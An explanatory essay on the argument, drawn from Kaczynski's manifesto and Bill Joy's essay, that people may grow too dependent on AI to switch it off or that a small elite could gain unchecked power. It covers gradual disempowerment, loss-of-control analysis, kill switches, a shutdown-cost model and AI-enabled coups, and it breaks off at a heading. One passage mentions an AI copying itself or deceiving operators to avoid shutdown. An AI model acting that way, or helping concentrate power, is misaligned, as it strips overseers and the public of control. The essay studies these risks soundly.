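# Dependence on machines that cannot be switched off, and the concentration of power in a technological elite

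## The two-part argument and where it came from

An old argument about automation holds that machines able to do most human work would threaten human freedom in one of two ways. A society might come to rely on the machines too heavily to switch them off, whatever they did. Or a few people might keep control of the machines and no longer need anyone else. Neither outcome requires hostile machines, because dependence can grow over time out of convenience, and people who like power could bring about the second outcome themselves.

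The best-known wording of the argument reached a wide public in April 2000, when Wired ran Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us*. Joy was an unlikely person to sound an alarm about computers, since he was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems and had written much of the Berkeley version of Unix. In the autumn of 1998 he ran into the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar, and Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The book predicted that people would gain near-immortality by merging with robotic technology, but Joy was most troubled by a passage it quoted about a much darker future. He learned only when he turned the page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber.

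Kaczynski (1942–2023) was an American mathematician who entered Harvard at 16 and in 1967 became the youngest assistant professor of mathematics in Berkeley's history. He quit two years later and went to live in a Montana cabin without electricity. Between 1978 and 1995 he carried out sixteen bomb attacks on scientists, businessmen and others. The attacks killed Hugh Scrutton, who owned a computer store, Thomas Mosser, an advertising executive, and Gilbert Murray, a timber lobbyist (Smithsonian magazine, *When the Unabomber Was Arrested*). They injured 23 people according to the magazine, and 24 according to the FBI's *The Unabomber* (2008). In 1995 Kaczynski offered to stop if newspapers printed his 35,000-word manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*. The Washington Post (1995) printed it that September, jointly with The New York Times. The FBI hoped that a reader would recognise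 the style, and Kaczynski's brother did. Federal agents arrested Kaczynski in April 1996. He pleaded guilty in 1998 and died in custody.

Kaczynski's bombs injured a friend of Joy's, the computer scientist David Gelernter. Joy called the bombings murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, but wrote that he "saw some merit in the reasoning in this single passage". Kaczynski's lawyers attributed his beliefs to illness, and his prosecutors called them a cover for hatred. Fleming (2024), in *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, examined the journals, drafts and letters and found that neither account holds up well. Kaczynski wanted revenge, and he also believed what he wrote. These findings about his motives are not evidence for or against the argument.

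*The Unabomber's Ethics* (2019), by the philosopher Ole Martin Moen, is one of the few careful criticisms of the manifesto. Moen reasons that leaving its ideas unexamined would be the worst outcome because they already circulate widely, and that an idea is not worthless merely because it moved someone to violence. He then rejects Kaczynski's larger case that industrial civilisation has been a disaster and that people should bring it down by any means. Moen argues that Kaczynski counts only the harms of technology and judges them by a lopsided standard. Kaczynski treats disease in a primitive tribe as something to accept stoically, but a harm caused by technology as an imposition. He also worries that modern people depend on power plants that may fail, but not that earlier people depended on rain that might not come.

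This criticism partly applies to the passage Joy quoted. Dependence itself is not new, so someone who fears dependence on machines has to show that it is worse than dependence on the weather, or harder to escape. But most of the passage consists of predictions about what people will delegate and who will hold the controls, and those predictions can be right whatever their author thought of modern medicine.

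### The passage in steps

Kaczynski begins with a supposition, so everything after it is conditional. Set out as premises, the paragraphs in The Washington Post run as follows.

1. Computer scientists build machines that can do all things better than people can.
2. Large, organised systems of machines then do all the work, and nobody needs human effort.
3. Either the machines make their own decisions without human oversight, or people keep control over them.

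Suppose first that the machines decide.

4. Machine decisions bring better results than human ones, so people hand over more and more of them.
5. Society grows more complex as the machines grow more capable, until people can no longer make the decisions that keep the system running.
6. By then people depend on the system so heavily that turning it off "would amount to suicide".
7. The machines are therefore in effective control, although nobody gave them power and they never seized it.

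Now suppose that people keep control.

8. Ordinary people may run their own cars and computers, but a tiny elite controls the large systems.
9. Better techniques give this elite a firmer hold over everyone else than elites have today.
10. Since nobody needs human labour, most people become "a useless burden on the system".
11. What happens to most people therefore depends on what the elite happens to be like.

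Kaczynski describes what the elite might do, depending on its character. A ruthless elite may simply exterminate everyone else. A humane one may use propaganda, or psychological and biological techniques, to lower the birth rate until most of humanity dies out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" may act as good shepherds, meeting everyone's physical needs, raising all children under psychologically hygienic conditions, finding each person a wholesome hobby, and giving "treatment" to anyone who stays dissatisfied. He thinks life would then be so purposeless that people would need biological or psychological engineering to tolerate it. They might be happy, but he says they would not be free and compares them to domestic animals.

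The first half is the cleverer argument. Each handover in step 4 is sensible on its own, but together they trap people in dependence on machines. Recent writers call a broader version of this drift gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state by delegating to AI in many small steps. Two mechanisms that Moen draws from elsewhere in Kaczynski's writing make the drift more plausible. The first is that surroundings adapt to a tool. Cars were a convenience at first, but cities then grew to suit drivers, and people who would rather have walked had to buy cars. The second, from Kaczynski's later book *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016), is competition. Groups that restrain their use of a technology lose ground to groups that do not, so a society might foresee the dependence and still fall into it.

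Steps 5 and 6 are separate claims, and either can be true without the other. No group of people could rank the world's web pages by hand as a search engine does, but nobody would starve without the ranking. A city's engineers may understand its water pumps perfectly, but the city would still be in grave trouble if the pumps stopped. Step 7 requires both claims to be true of the same systems. If people could still make the decisions, they could overrule the machines without turning them off, and if they could live without the system, they could turn it off.

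Step 1, however, is far stronger than the argument needs. The first half could hold even if machines made better decisions only about electricity, food supply and payments. The second half would hold if machines replaced just the workers, officials and soldiers an elite relies on. Step 10 also assumes, without saying so, that rulers were restrained mainly by their need for people's labour. If laws, beliefs or rival powers did most of the restraining, losing that need would matter much less. Kaczynski offers no argument for this assumption.

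### Do the two halves cover everything?

Step 3 covers every case if control is all or nothing, but in practice control comes in degrees, and people may watch some systems closely and others hardly at all. The larger gap is at step 8, where Kaczynski moves from "people keep control" to "a tiny elite keeps control" and supports this only by remarking that things are like that already. He does not show that elected governments, courts, competing firms or a large number of owners could not share control of the large systems.

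Joy's quotation stops just before the paragraphs in which Kaczynski hedges. In those paragraphs, which The Washington Post printed, he considers what happens if artificial intelligence fails. Machines take only the simpler tasks, less able workers become surplus, and those who keep their jobs face endless demands for training and docility. He also allows for mixed outcomes, such as a world where machines do most of the work of practical importance and people keep busy shining each other's shoes. He admits that his scenarios "do not exhaust all the possibilities", but says he can envision no plausible one that is more palatable. His inability to imagine a better outcome doesn't show that none is possible, so sceptics can reasonably ask for a stronger argument.

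The two halves can also come true together. An elite might control a system that everyone, the elite included, needs in order to live. It could not turn the whole system off without endangering itself, so it would be as dependent on the machines as anybody else. But it might well be able to cut off one person, one town or one rival, and the more those people depended on the system, the stronger that threat would be. This mixed case seems at least as likely as either pure one, because whoever builds and runs a system that others cannot do without is well placed to keep control of it. It also complicates the search for a remedy, because a person with the authority to shut down such a system has much the kind of power that the second half warns about.

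Joy developed neither half of the argument very far. He mainly took from the passage a lesson about unintended consequences, which he compared to the resistant bacteria that followed the overuse of antibiotics. He himself feared self-copying robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines, which individuals could make and control without large factories or rare materials. This is nearly the reverse of rule by an elite, because destructive power would spread too widely. He proposed "relinquishment", a deliberate halt to the most dangerous lines of research, with inspections on a scale that he admitted would strain privacy and freedom of action.

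The essay drew critics within months, but the most telling response is one Joy reports himself. He showed the passages that disturbed him to Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, who answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis was talking about humans merging with machines, a prospect he seems to have been at peace with, but his answer also fairly describes step 4.

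### Butler, Forster and Wiener

The fear predates Kaczynski's version by more than 130 years. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper. Half joking, he applied natural selection to machinery and predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, owned but well looked after, and probably better off than in the wild. Kaczynski uses the same image of domestic animals, with a human elite as the master. Butler demanded the destruction of every machine. He also anticipated step 6 of the argument, writing that if anyone objected that this was impossible, the objection proved that the harm was already done and that human servitude had begun in earnest.

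Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that got rid of its machines after much haggling over the cut-off date. Anything in use for more than 271 years could stay. A civil war followed, and the opponents of machinery won. The scholar whose treatise had turned the country against machines concedes that the timing is bad. The population has grown because of steam power, so suddenly withdrawing it would be like doubling the population with no extra food, rather than returning people to life before steam. He still wants to get rid of the machines because he thinks they will otherwise gradually supersede people.

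E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909) imagines the stage after that. Humanity lives underground, one person to a cell, and a worldwide Machine supplies air, food, music and conversation. A Central Committee exists, but it only announces developments it did not cause, and no one understands the Machine as a whole. When faults appear, people complain, then grow used to them. Then the Machine stops, and they die. Forster adds a danger missing from the passage Joy quoted. A system that nobody dares to switch off can also fail by itself, so dependence would be a serious matter even if the machines made only good decisions.

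In "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", published in Science in 1960, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued that people can lose effective control of a machine they understand in principle because it acts faster than they can follow. He compared this to a driver who sees a wall but brakes too late. He concluded that if people cannot interfere efficiently once a machine is running, they had better be sure beforehand that its purpose is one they really want. Wiener's driver could stop without serious loss but lacks the time, whereas Butler's Erewhonians have plenty of time but would suffer ruinous losses if they stopped their machines.

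All three mainly concern the first half of the argument. Fears of a small group with total control come from a separate tradition of political writing, which includes George Orwell and, more recently, work on AI-assisted coups.

### The switch that people cannot afford to use

"We can't turn it off" may describe three different situations. In the first, there is no switch. For example, when a developer publishes the trained parameters of an AI model, anyone with suitable hardware can keep a copy, and no single switch can stop them all. In the second, there is a switch, but the machine works against its use, for instance by copying itself elsewhere or deceiving its operators. AI safety researchers study this possibility, but Kaczynski sets it aside, writing that he is not suggesting the machines would "willfully seize power". The first half of his argument is about the third situation, in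 which the switch works and people could use it but are afraid to.

Here, people depend on a system when losing it would cause serious harm before a replacement could work. Shutdown is infeasible when it is technically possible but would cause more total harm than those in charge are willing or able to bear. That total includes the loss of everything that relies on the system.

A rough sum shows what drives the cost. If losing a system does harm at an average rate *h* per day, and a replacement takes *T* days to get working, then

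shutdown cost ≈ *h* × *T* + whatever never recovers.

The claim that switching off would be suicide implies that *h* and *T* are both very large for the same system, but they need not be. Losing a payments network might do enormous damage per day, but little in total if a second network could take over within the hour. An archive might take ten years to rebuild while hardly anyone suffered in the meantime. A tested fallback, human or mechanical, lowers *h*, *T* or both. Staged withdrawal, which means removing a system over weeks or years while substitutes come in, aims to let most of *T* pass before the system is switched off. Deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice, lengthens *T* if people were going to replace the system. This calculation is crude because harm seldom arrives at a steady rate. A town with a week's food in store barely notices the first day without deliveries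 but is desperate by the tenth.

The words "will or can" in the definition matter too, because a government might be able to bear a shutdown and still refuse one if the harm would come before an election and the benefit after it. A shutdown that would benefit society as a whole might also never happen if the people who would have to order it would lose the most. But refusing to switch something off doesn't always mean losing control of it. Nobody turns off the water supply, for example, yet people still control it. Dependence becomes a problem when a system does something that people would stop if they could bear the consequences of switching it off.

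### Which freedom is at stake?

Kaczynski ties freedom to what he calls the power process, which is having a real goal, working for it and reaching it. This view is idiosyncratic, and the argument does not depend on it. Two better-known accounts of freedom make clearer the threat to freedom described in each half of the argument.

In his 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty", Isaiah Berlin described negative liberty, in which people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with what they could otherwise do. He contrasted it with positive liberty, being one's own master, which he thought tyrants found easy to abuse. Philip Pettit replied in *Republicanism* (1997) that freedom requires more than an absence of interference. A slave whose kindly master never gives an order faces no interference, yet does everything by the master's permission. For Pettit, people are free when nobody dominates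 them, meaning that nobody has unchecked power to interfere in their choices.

The good shepherds in Kaczynski's passage deny their subjects freedom on both accounts, because compulsory treatment is interference. Their subjects' contentment does not change this. Berlin himself came to see that if freedom meant only getting what one wants, a ruler could make people free by teaching them to want less. A kinder elite than Kaczynski's might own the machines, pay everyone a generous income, censor nothing and force treatment on no one. By Berlin's measure, people there might be very free, perhaps freer than most are now, since they would have no boss to obey. Berlin accepted that negative liberty is compatible with some kinds of autocracy, and that a liberal-minded despot may leave his subjects a good deal of it. But they would not be free at all by Pettit's measure, because their income would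 last only as long as the elite's goodwill, and they would have no vote, court or strike with which to defend it.

Some philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, doubt that the difference is so great. They hold that unchecked power is bad because it makes future interference more likely, and that this can be counted in an account like Berlin's. The dispute may matter less than it seems in the case of the kindly elite. Over several generations, the chance of an unkind successor is not small, so both sides have reason to object to the arrangement before anyone abuses it.

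The first half of the argument fits less neatly. For Pettit, only agents, meaning persons or organised groups, can dominate people, so a drought can ruin them without dominating them. A network of machines that people depend on too heavily to turn off might be more like an agent or more like a drought, and Kaczynski does not claim that it has a will of its own. If it is like a drought, people have lost the collective ability to choose a different way of life, even though each of them may go about unhindered. But if a company or a ministry controls the network and can change the terms for people who have no way to leave, they are subject to its unchecked power in Pettit's sense, even if it treats them politely.

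## The case that dependence makes shutdown too costly

The best case for the first half of the argument is that shutting down machines can become more harmful over the years without anyone intending it. For this to happen, machines must take over some essential work, and the other ways of doing that work must disappear.

A hypothetical food wholesaler buys an AI system to decide what to order, which growers to buy from, and which lorries should carry it where. At first, human buyers check the orders. If the system misbehaves, the managing director can cancel it and lose perhaps a week's profit.

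### How ordinary decisions raise the cost

The system wastes less food than the buyers did, so the wholesaler cuts its prices and wins supermarkets from its rivals, who buy similar systems to win them back. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, an introduction to the subject from a nonprofit that gives careers advice, points out that early adopters feel successful, not that they are losing control, and that their success persuades competitors to follow. Later, a board that overrules its AI advisers may see the share price fall because the machines had the better strategy. Holding back puts a firm at a disadvantage every month, whereas dependence hurts it only if it ever needs to stop using the system. A rule for all the rivals at once, such as one requiring human buyers to place a tenth of all orders, would keep competition from pushing them into full dependence, though firms abroad might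 undercut those that obeyed it. Rivals would also have no need to copy the wholesaler if its system ordered no better than the buyers.

Next, other businesses build on the wholesaler's system. Supermarkets link their stockrooms to it and give up their own forecasts, lorry firms plan routes around its orders, and growers plant what it predicts will sell. Switching it off would now disrupt these businesses too, so each day without it would do more harm, even though the wholesaler relies on it no more than before. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes how proprietary interfaces, tools that fit only one product and staff who know only that product make it expensive to change software supplier. A firm that has AI models write its programs can come to depend on those particular models, which the paper calls "software production lock-in". Such a firm might need its old supplier's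 help even to build the replacement.

Shared standards and interchangeable suppliers would help, but mainly against the loss of a single supplier. In the Arizona Daily Star's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, explains why it is hard to stop a rogue AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself. An agent cut off from OpenAI, he says, can switch to Anthropic, then to other American companies' models, and finally to a Chinese one. The same flexibility would let the wholesaler quickly replace one faulty model, but it would not help if all the models shared the fault and had to stop.

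After three years without a serious failure, the human buyers look like an unnecessary expense. The wholesaler dismisses most of them, the others retire, and nobody updates the list of growers' telephone numbers. Going back to manual ordering would now take months instead of days. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative paper about government around 2049, argues that institutions regard human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and rationally remove it, until people lack the expertise to contest what the machines decide. Keeping some buyers in practice would preserve manual ordering as a fallback, and *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a mathematical model of skill loss, recommends regular practice without AI for this reason. But practice costs wages every year and looks like waste until there is an emergency.

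By this time many people have an interest in keeping the system running. The supplier earns fees from it, managers have staked their reputations on it, and pension funds own shares in both companies. Their support may be sincere, since they see the system's benefits every day. Most of the people whom a shutdown would save from a future disaster don't know it, so they are unlikely to organise. A government could reduce the influence of these interests by compensating those who would lose from a shutdown, or by giving the decision to somebody who wouldn't. Opposing interests may also arise without government action. An insurer that would have to pay for the disaster has a strong reason to want the system off, as does a rival supplier.

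Meanwhile the managing director still has the right to cancel. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe organisations in this position, which keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it but have no workable alternative to it. They don't think this is inevitable, and they recommend independent fallbacks, retained expertise and tested changeover procedures. The tests matter because a cancellation clause doesn't show how much disruption cancelling would cause. The surest way to find out is to try it, perhaps in one region for one day.

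*Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, distinguishes path dependence, in which past decisions make some later choices more expensive, from lock-in, which makes the alternatives impossible. The wholesaler has drifted from path dependence towards lock-in, though nobody there decided that it should.

A story with this many steps has many chances to fail, but most of the steps only add to the cost of shutdown, which can become very expensive even if one or two never happen. Only the loss of the fallback is necessary. If human buyers could take over within a day, it would hardly matter how many supermarkets had connected to the system or how many shareholders favoured it. The case therefore depends heavily on the claim that firms and governments let their fallbacks decay, which can be tested against evidence.

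### When institutions no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a broader argument about whole societies. They observe that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well, if roughly. This is partly because people control them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. They argue that it is also because these institutions can't work without people, and so have to keep people alive and reasonably willing to take part. If AI systems do the work instead, institutions lose that reason to look after people, and the deliberate controls weaken too. AI systems may also pursue whatever an institution rewards, such as profit, more ruthlessly than human staff would. AI systems could have all these effects while simply following instructions.

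Most people influence what the economy produces by spending their wages, since firms make what people will buy. Workers can also strike, or refuse to do work they find repugnant. As AI takes over more of the work, a smaller share of income goes to people, and firms have less reason to produce for them. In the milder version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people grow richer while their share of the economy shrinks, so the loss is easy to miss. In the harsher version, they struggle to meet basic needs in an extraordinarily wealthy economy. Competition drives the change, as it did among the wholesalers, and expectations speed it up. Young people won't train for jobs they expect machines to take, and employers won't pay to train them, so human skills can run short before the machines are good enough to replace them. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment.

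Culture has also depended on people, because customs and beliefs needed human minds to carry them. A creed that destroyed its believers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can write, select and pass on stories and arguments, and in time they may make up much of the audience too. The spread of an idea would then depend less on whether it benefits people. 80,000 Hours gives the example of media companies that use AI to make ever more addictive entertainment, which gradually becomes a means of political persuasion. Individuals would also find it hard to opt out, because a person who avoids AI becomes more isolated as more friends, employers and officials communicate through it.

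Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Because those people can refuse, rulers have to take some notice of them even where elections are weak. If AI-run firms paid most of the taxes and AI systems did most of the administration and policing, citizens might keep their votes but lose this leverage. Ministers might not have much control either. 80,000 Hours imagines officials who don't understand the systems running key services well enough to change what those systems do.

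When one of these institutions drifts, people normally use another to correct it. Voters get the state to regulate firms, or newspapers shame the state into acting. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that the drift may spread, because economic power shapes political decisions and the stories a culture tells, and cultural change in turn affects how people vote and what they buy. For instance, firms that employ almost nobody but pay for most election campaigns might obtain a tax law that favours machines over workers. That would leave people with less money and so less influence over the next law, while media under the same owners presented all this as progress. Each round would make it harder to find an institution that could reverse the process.

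This is a bolder claim than the claim that shutdown is infeasible. The wholesaler's director can still order a shutdown but is deterred by the cost. At the end of the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people might be able to withstand a shutdown and still have no institution through which they could decide on one.

Their suggested remedies include measuring how much influence people keep in each domain, requiring human oversight, taxing AI revenue, strengthening democratic processes, and studying how to align a whole society instead of one machine. They admit that these have limits, since those who hold back fall behind their competitors unless countries agree on restraint together. They also think nobody yet has a convincing picture of a society that uses highly capable AI throughout while people keep real influence over it.

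The version in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, *Position*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), is a position paper, so it argues for a view and reports no experiments. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The outcome could be quite different if progress stalled halfway, or if mass unemployment provoked a revolt at the polls while votes still counted. People might also keep their spending power by living off shares in the machines, but their property would then depend on the protection of a state that no longer needed them. 80,000 Hours considers the problem potentially very important but is very uncertain how likely it is. One possible reason for doubt it mentions is that advanced AI may help people solve this problem if they avoid its other dangers.

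There is little direct evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, looked for patterns in which reliance on a model distorts a user's picture of reality, value judgements or actions. It treats deference as harmful only when it leads to such distortions. The study connects to the larger argument by suggesting that if people working with AI outcompeted people working alone, but produced work that strayed from their own values, important work might drift away from human values even though a person took part in all of it. It also describes the scenario in Kulveit and colleagues as more permanent, structural and pervasive than these distortions, so finding them in individual users wouldn't establish that scenario.

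### Controllers who see the danger and do nothing

Safety engineers have terms to describe the situation of the wholesaler's director. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply to AI a method well established in safety-critical industries. STAMP, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes, treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works as it should. A controller, who may be a person, sends commands to a process and receives reports back. An accident happens when the commands fail to keep the process within safe limits.

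System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the procedure for finding such failures in advance. Analysts list the losses they want to avoid, map who controls what, work out how each command could go wrong, and then look for causes. A command can be missing when it is needed, given when it isn't needed, given at the wrong time, or continued for the wrong length of time.

Shutdown is infeasible when no one will give the command. Barrett and colleagues describe controllers who recognise that they should take an AI system offline or restrict it, but are unwilling to because they or others depend on it. The dependence may be economic, when a firm relies on the revenue; operational, when essential services would stop; or political, when powerful investors resist any limit on their returns. It may also be psychological, when decision-makers have committed so much money and reputation to a project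 that they can't admit it has gone wrong. Psychological dependence can prevent a shutdown even when it would cause little loss.

Under this method, the failure lies in how the controller chooses actions, so engineers could test the switch every week and never discover the problem. Barrett and colleagues also describe how safeguards weaken. After a period without accidents, people conclude that the precautions were unnecessary, though they may only have been lucky, and relax them. Weaknesses accumulate until some event exposes several together. The wholesaler made this mistake when it dismissed its buyers because three years had passed without trouble, and regular audits might have caught it.

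The analysis identifies ways that control can fail but does not estimate how often they occur. It covers only a simple arrangement in which people control a process that contains an AI system already in operation. Its worked example is a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI agents to look for bomb threats in chats. It is therefore better evidence that the unwilling controller is a recognisable type of failure than that this failure is common.

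A controller may also hesitate because the only available way to stop an AI would also stop services people need. In September 2026 Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, told the news agency AFP that whoever deployed an AI agent can stop it by denying it computing power. But he said this will get harder as institutions and businesses automate more of daily life with AI, because all the legitimate functions that use the same computing power will "also grind to a stop". He called the costs and drawbacks "enormous". NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, which carries the interview, also quotes Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, who thinks talk of kill switches can encourage the misleading idea that AI's greatest risk is a will of its own. He considers our growing dependence the more concrete risk.

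By Papernot's argument, the disruption a shutdown causes depends on how precisely operators can target it. If a data centre can isolate one faulty agent, stopping it may disrupt almost nothing else. If the operator can only cut the power, the shutdown disrupts every hospital and tax office that uses the same machines. Anthropic faced a problem of this kind in 2026, when the American government ordered it to deny foreign nationals access to two models. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* reports that Anthropic had to cut off everyone because it couldn't tell users apart. Better isolation would help against a single faulty agent, but not if the danger lay in the model that all the legitimate users needed. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, would reduce the disruption another way, by restricting the training of new models while letting existing ones keep running unless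 they are catastrophically dangerous.

Businesses have begun to worry about losing AI models to such a switch. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that the sudden loss of a model could disrupt work overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security expects smaller companies to suffer most, because they can't afford to invest in a wide range of models. Both men's companies sell security products, which gives them some reason to stress the danger, but they describe the same costs as Papernot, from the customer's side.

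### A threshold for switching off

A small decision model, with numbers invented purely for illustration, shows how dependence changes the decision. Let *p* be the probability that a system will cause a disaster if it keeps running, *L* the loss in that disaster, and *C* the shutdown cost. Leaving the system on costs *p* × *L* on average, and switching it off costs *C* for certain. Assuming that a shutdown removes the danger completely, it is worthwhile only when

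*p* × *L* > *C*, or in other words *p* > *C* / *L*.

Suppose that *L* is 1,000. While the human buyers are still at their desks, *C* is 20, so those in charge should switch the system off as soon as the probability of disaster exceeds 2%. Once the buyers have gone and half the food trade relies on the system, *C* is 300 and the threshold is 30%. People should then tolerate far more danger from the system, although it is no safer. If *p* is 10%, for example, the expected loss from leaving the system on is 100. Having a switch reduces that loss by 80 when *C* is 20, but by nothing when *C* is 300, even though the switch still works, because using it would then do more harm than leaving the system on.

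Kaczynski's "suicide" is the case where *C* equals *L*. The threshold is then 100%, and switching off would be as bad as certain disaster. If the disaster were human extinction, a shutdown would have to kill everybody to be that bad, which few shutdowns would. But shutdown can be infeasible even if "suicide" is an exaggeration, because a threshold of 30% would already stop most governments from acting on a warning.

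A staged withdrawal costs much less. If it costs 50, the threshold falls to 5%, provided the disaster doesn't arrive during the withdrawal. If half the danger falls within that period, the withdrawal prevents only the other half, and the threshold doubles to 10%. If more than five-sixths of the danger falls within it, the threshold for staged withdrawal rises above 30%, and immediate shutdown becomes the better choice despite its cost. Staged withdrawal is therefore better suited to a danger that builds slowly, and is a poor response if disaster may strike this week.

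The model assumes that one decision-maker bears all the costs, which is rarely true. Suppose that a shutdown would cost society only 20, of which the firm running the system would pay 15. In a disaster the firm could lose at most its own value, say 50, because bankruptcy would leave everyone else with the rest of the 1,000 loss. The firm's threshold is then 15/50, or 30%, which would be society's threshold if a shutdown cost it 300. Officials may instead switch the system off too soon if voters would blame them for a disaster but not for the benefits lost in a shutdown.

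No one knows *p* either. We have no long record of disasters from advanced AI to calculate it from, so estimates can differ widely. If one adviser puts *p* at 3% and another puts it at 25%, both will favor a shutdown when *C* is 20. When *C* is 100, the threshold is 10%, so only the second adviser will favor a shutdown, and everyone with a stake in the system will have a reason to side with the first.

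Delay makes matters worse, because dependence can grow while people wait for better evidence. Suppose the best estimate of *p* this year is 1% and the threshold is 2%, so those in charge carry on. Five years later, the evidence has raised the estimate to 25%, but growing dependence has raised the threshold to 30%, so they carry on again. Both decisions are correct by this reckoning, yet society now lives with a one in four chance of disaster. To avoid this, they would have had to count the rise in *C* against waiting, and competition gives each firm little reason to do that.

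### Does a high cost only mean that the system is good?

Cutting off the electricity supply would be catastrophic, but hardly anyone concludes that electrification was a mistake. A sceptic can argue the same way about AI. People come to depend on things that serve them well, so if shutting a system down would do great harm, that is merely a sign that it provides a large benefit, and people are sensible to be reluctant to give it up.

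This is probably right about electricity, but a system's benefit and the harm from shutting it down are measured against different alternatives. The benefit of the wholesaler's system is its improvement on the human buyers it replaced, which might be a few per cent off the price of food. The harm from shutting it down depends on what is left without it, which may be empty shelves once those buyers have been dismissed. A modest improvement can therefore make shutdown enormously harmful if it drives out the alternative completely.

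A wholesaler deciding whether to dismiss its buyers would weigh its own share of the shutdown cost, but ignore the cost it adds for everyone else. Suppose that a hundred wholesalers can each save 1 by scrapping their fallbacks, and that if they all do so, *C* rises from 20 to 300. Let *p* be 20% and *L* 1,000 as before. With the fallbacks in place, society would switch the system off and lose 20. Without them, the threshold for switching off is 30%, which is above *p*, so society leaves the system on and bears an average loss of 200. The wholesalers have saved 100 at a cost to society of 180. Even if they bore that whole cost equally, each would save 1 and lose 1.8. But a wholesaler that kept its fallback would give up its saving of 1 and get back only a hundredth of the resulting benefit, about 0.02, so they all scrap their fallbacks and end up worse off.

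*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) reaches a related result by adapting the economist Brian Arthur's model of technological lock-in, in which a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. In the adapted model, users' gains depend on the quality of their results relative to their effort. Delegating everything looks excellent at first because effort falls while quality holds up. As delegation spreads, errors pass unnoticed and people become worse at judging the results, so the strategy that suited each user turns out badly for users as a group. The model is about the quality of work, not the harm a shutdown would cause, but in both cases people acting for good individual reasons produce an outcome that none of them wants.

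The reply has limits. Adopters also ignore some of the benefits they bring to others. When another supermarket joins the wholesaler's system, for instance, the forecasts may improve for all the rest, and this could outweigh the added shutdown cost. Some organisations also bear nearly the whole shutdown cost themselves. A railway that owns its track, trains and signals has good reason to keep its manual procedures working. A system may therefore have a high shutdown cost because it is very good, or because it is mediocre and its users abandoned the alternatives. To tell which, one has to find out what the system replaced and how much of that still works.

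## The case that a small group could gain unchecked power

Whoever controls a system that others depend on too much to switch off has a good deal of power over them. But a small group could gain unchecked power even without that dependence, if machines did the work for which rulers and owners have always needed other people.

An early version of this worry concerned weapons. In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, George Orwell complained that newspapers had hardly discussed how difficult the bomb was to make. He argued that when the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, the age generally tends towards despotism, and when it is cheap and simple, "the common people have a chance". He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones. He thought the American and French revolutions succeeded because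 of the musket, which gunsmiths almost anywhere could make.

The atomic bomb seemed so expensive that only three or four countries could build one. Orwell expected two or three super-states to agree tacitly never to use it on each other and to threaten only people who couldn't retaliate, who would then lose all power to revolt. He thought a bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have returned the world to barbarism, but might also have ended the centralised police state. Bill Joy later feared something close to the first outcome.

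Orwell was right about the long standoff between super-states but too pessimistic about subject peoples. Most colonies became independent over the next thirty years, many of them from countries that had the bomb. One reason may be that the weapons he called tyrannical still needed a great many people. A battleship had a crew of a thousand or more, who could mutiny, and it came from a dockyard whose workers could strike. Few could afford such weapons, and those who could were limited in what they could do because they needed so many people to cooperate. Advanced AI might also be expensive to own but need hardly anybody to operate it.

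AI is hard to place on Orwell's scale, however. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) is very expensive, but copying a finished one is cheap. Published models can therefore spread widely, much as rifles reached even small nations in Orwell's account. But few companies or governments can afford the data centres to run millions of copies at once.

### The people who could refuse

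As Kulveit and colleagues point out, rulers must take some account of the soldiers, officials and taxpayers who could refuse them. Those people can also work slowly, leak plans or leave. Much of this restraint is invisible, because a ruler who expects refusals may never give the order. Owners of firms are in a similar position with their staff.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) builds on this observation. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle very capable AI. They argue that if machines could do the work of soldiers, officials and other staff for one person, that person would no longer need anyone's cooperation, so others could not restrain that person by withholding it. Kaczynski assumed that rulers' need for people's labour restrains them, and Forethought's researchers explain how this restraint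 works and how it could end.

People would probably not lose all this leverage at once. Software might replace tax inspectors and censors long before robots could replace infantry. A government that drew most of its income from AI companies could ignore a tax strike but would still have to worry that its police might refuse orders.

### Twenty people and an unlawful order

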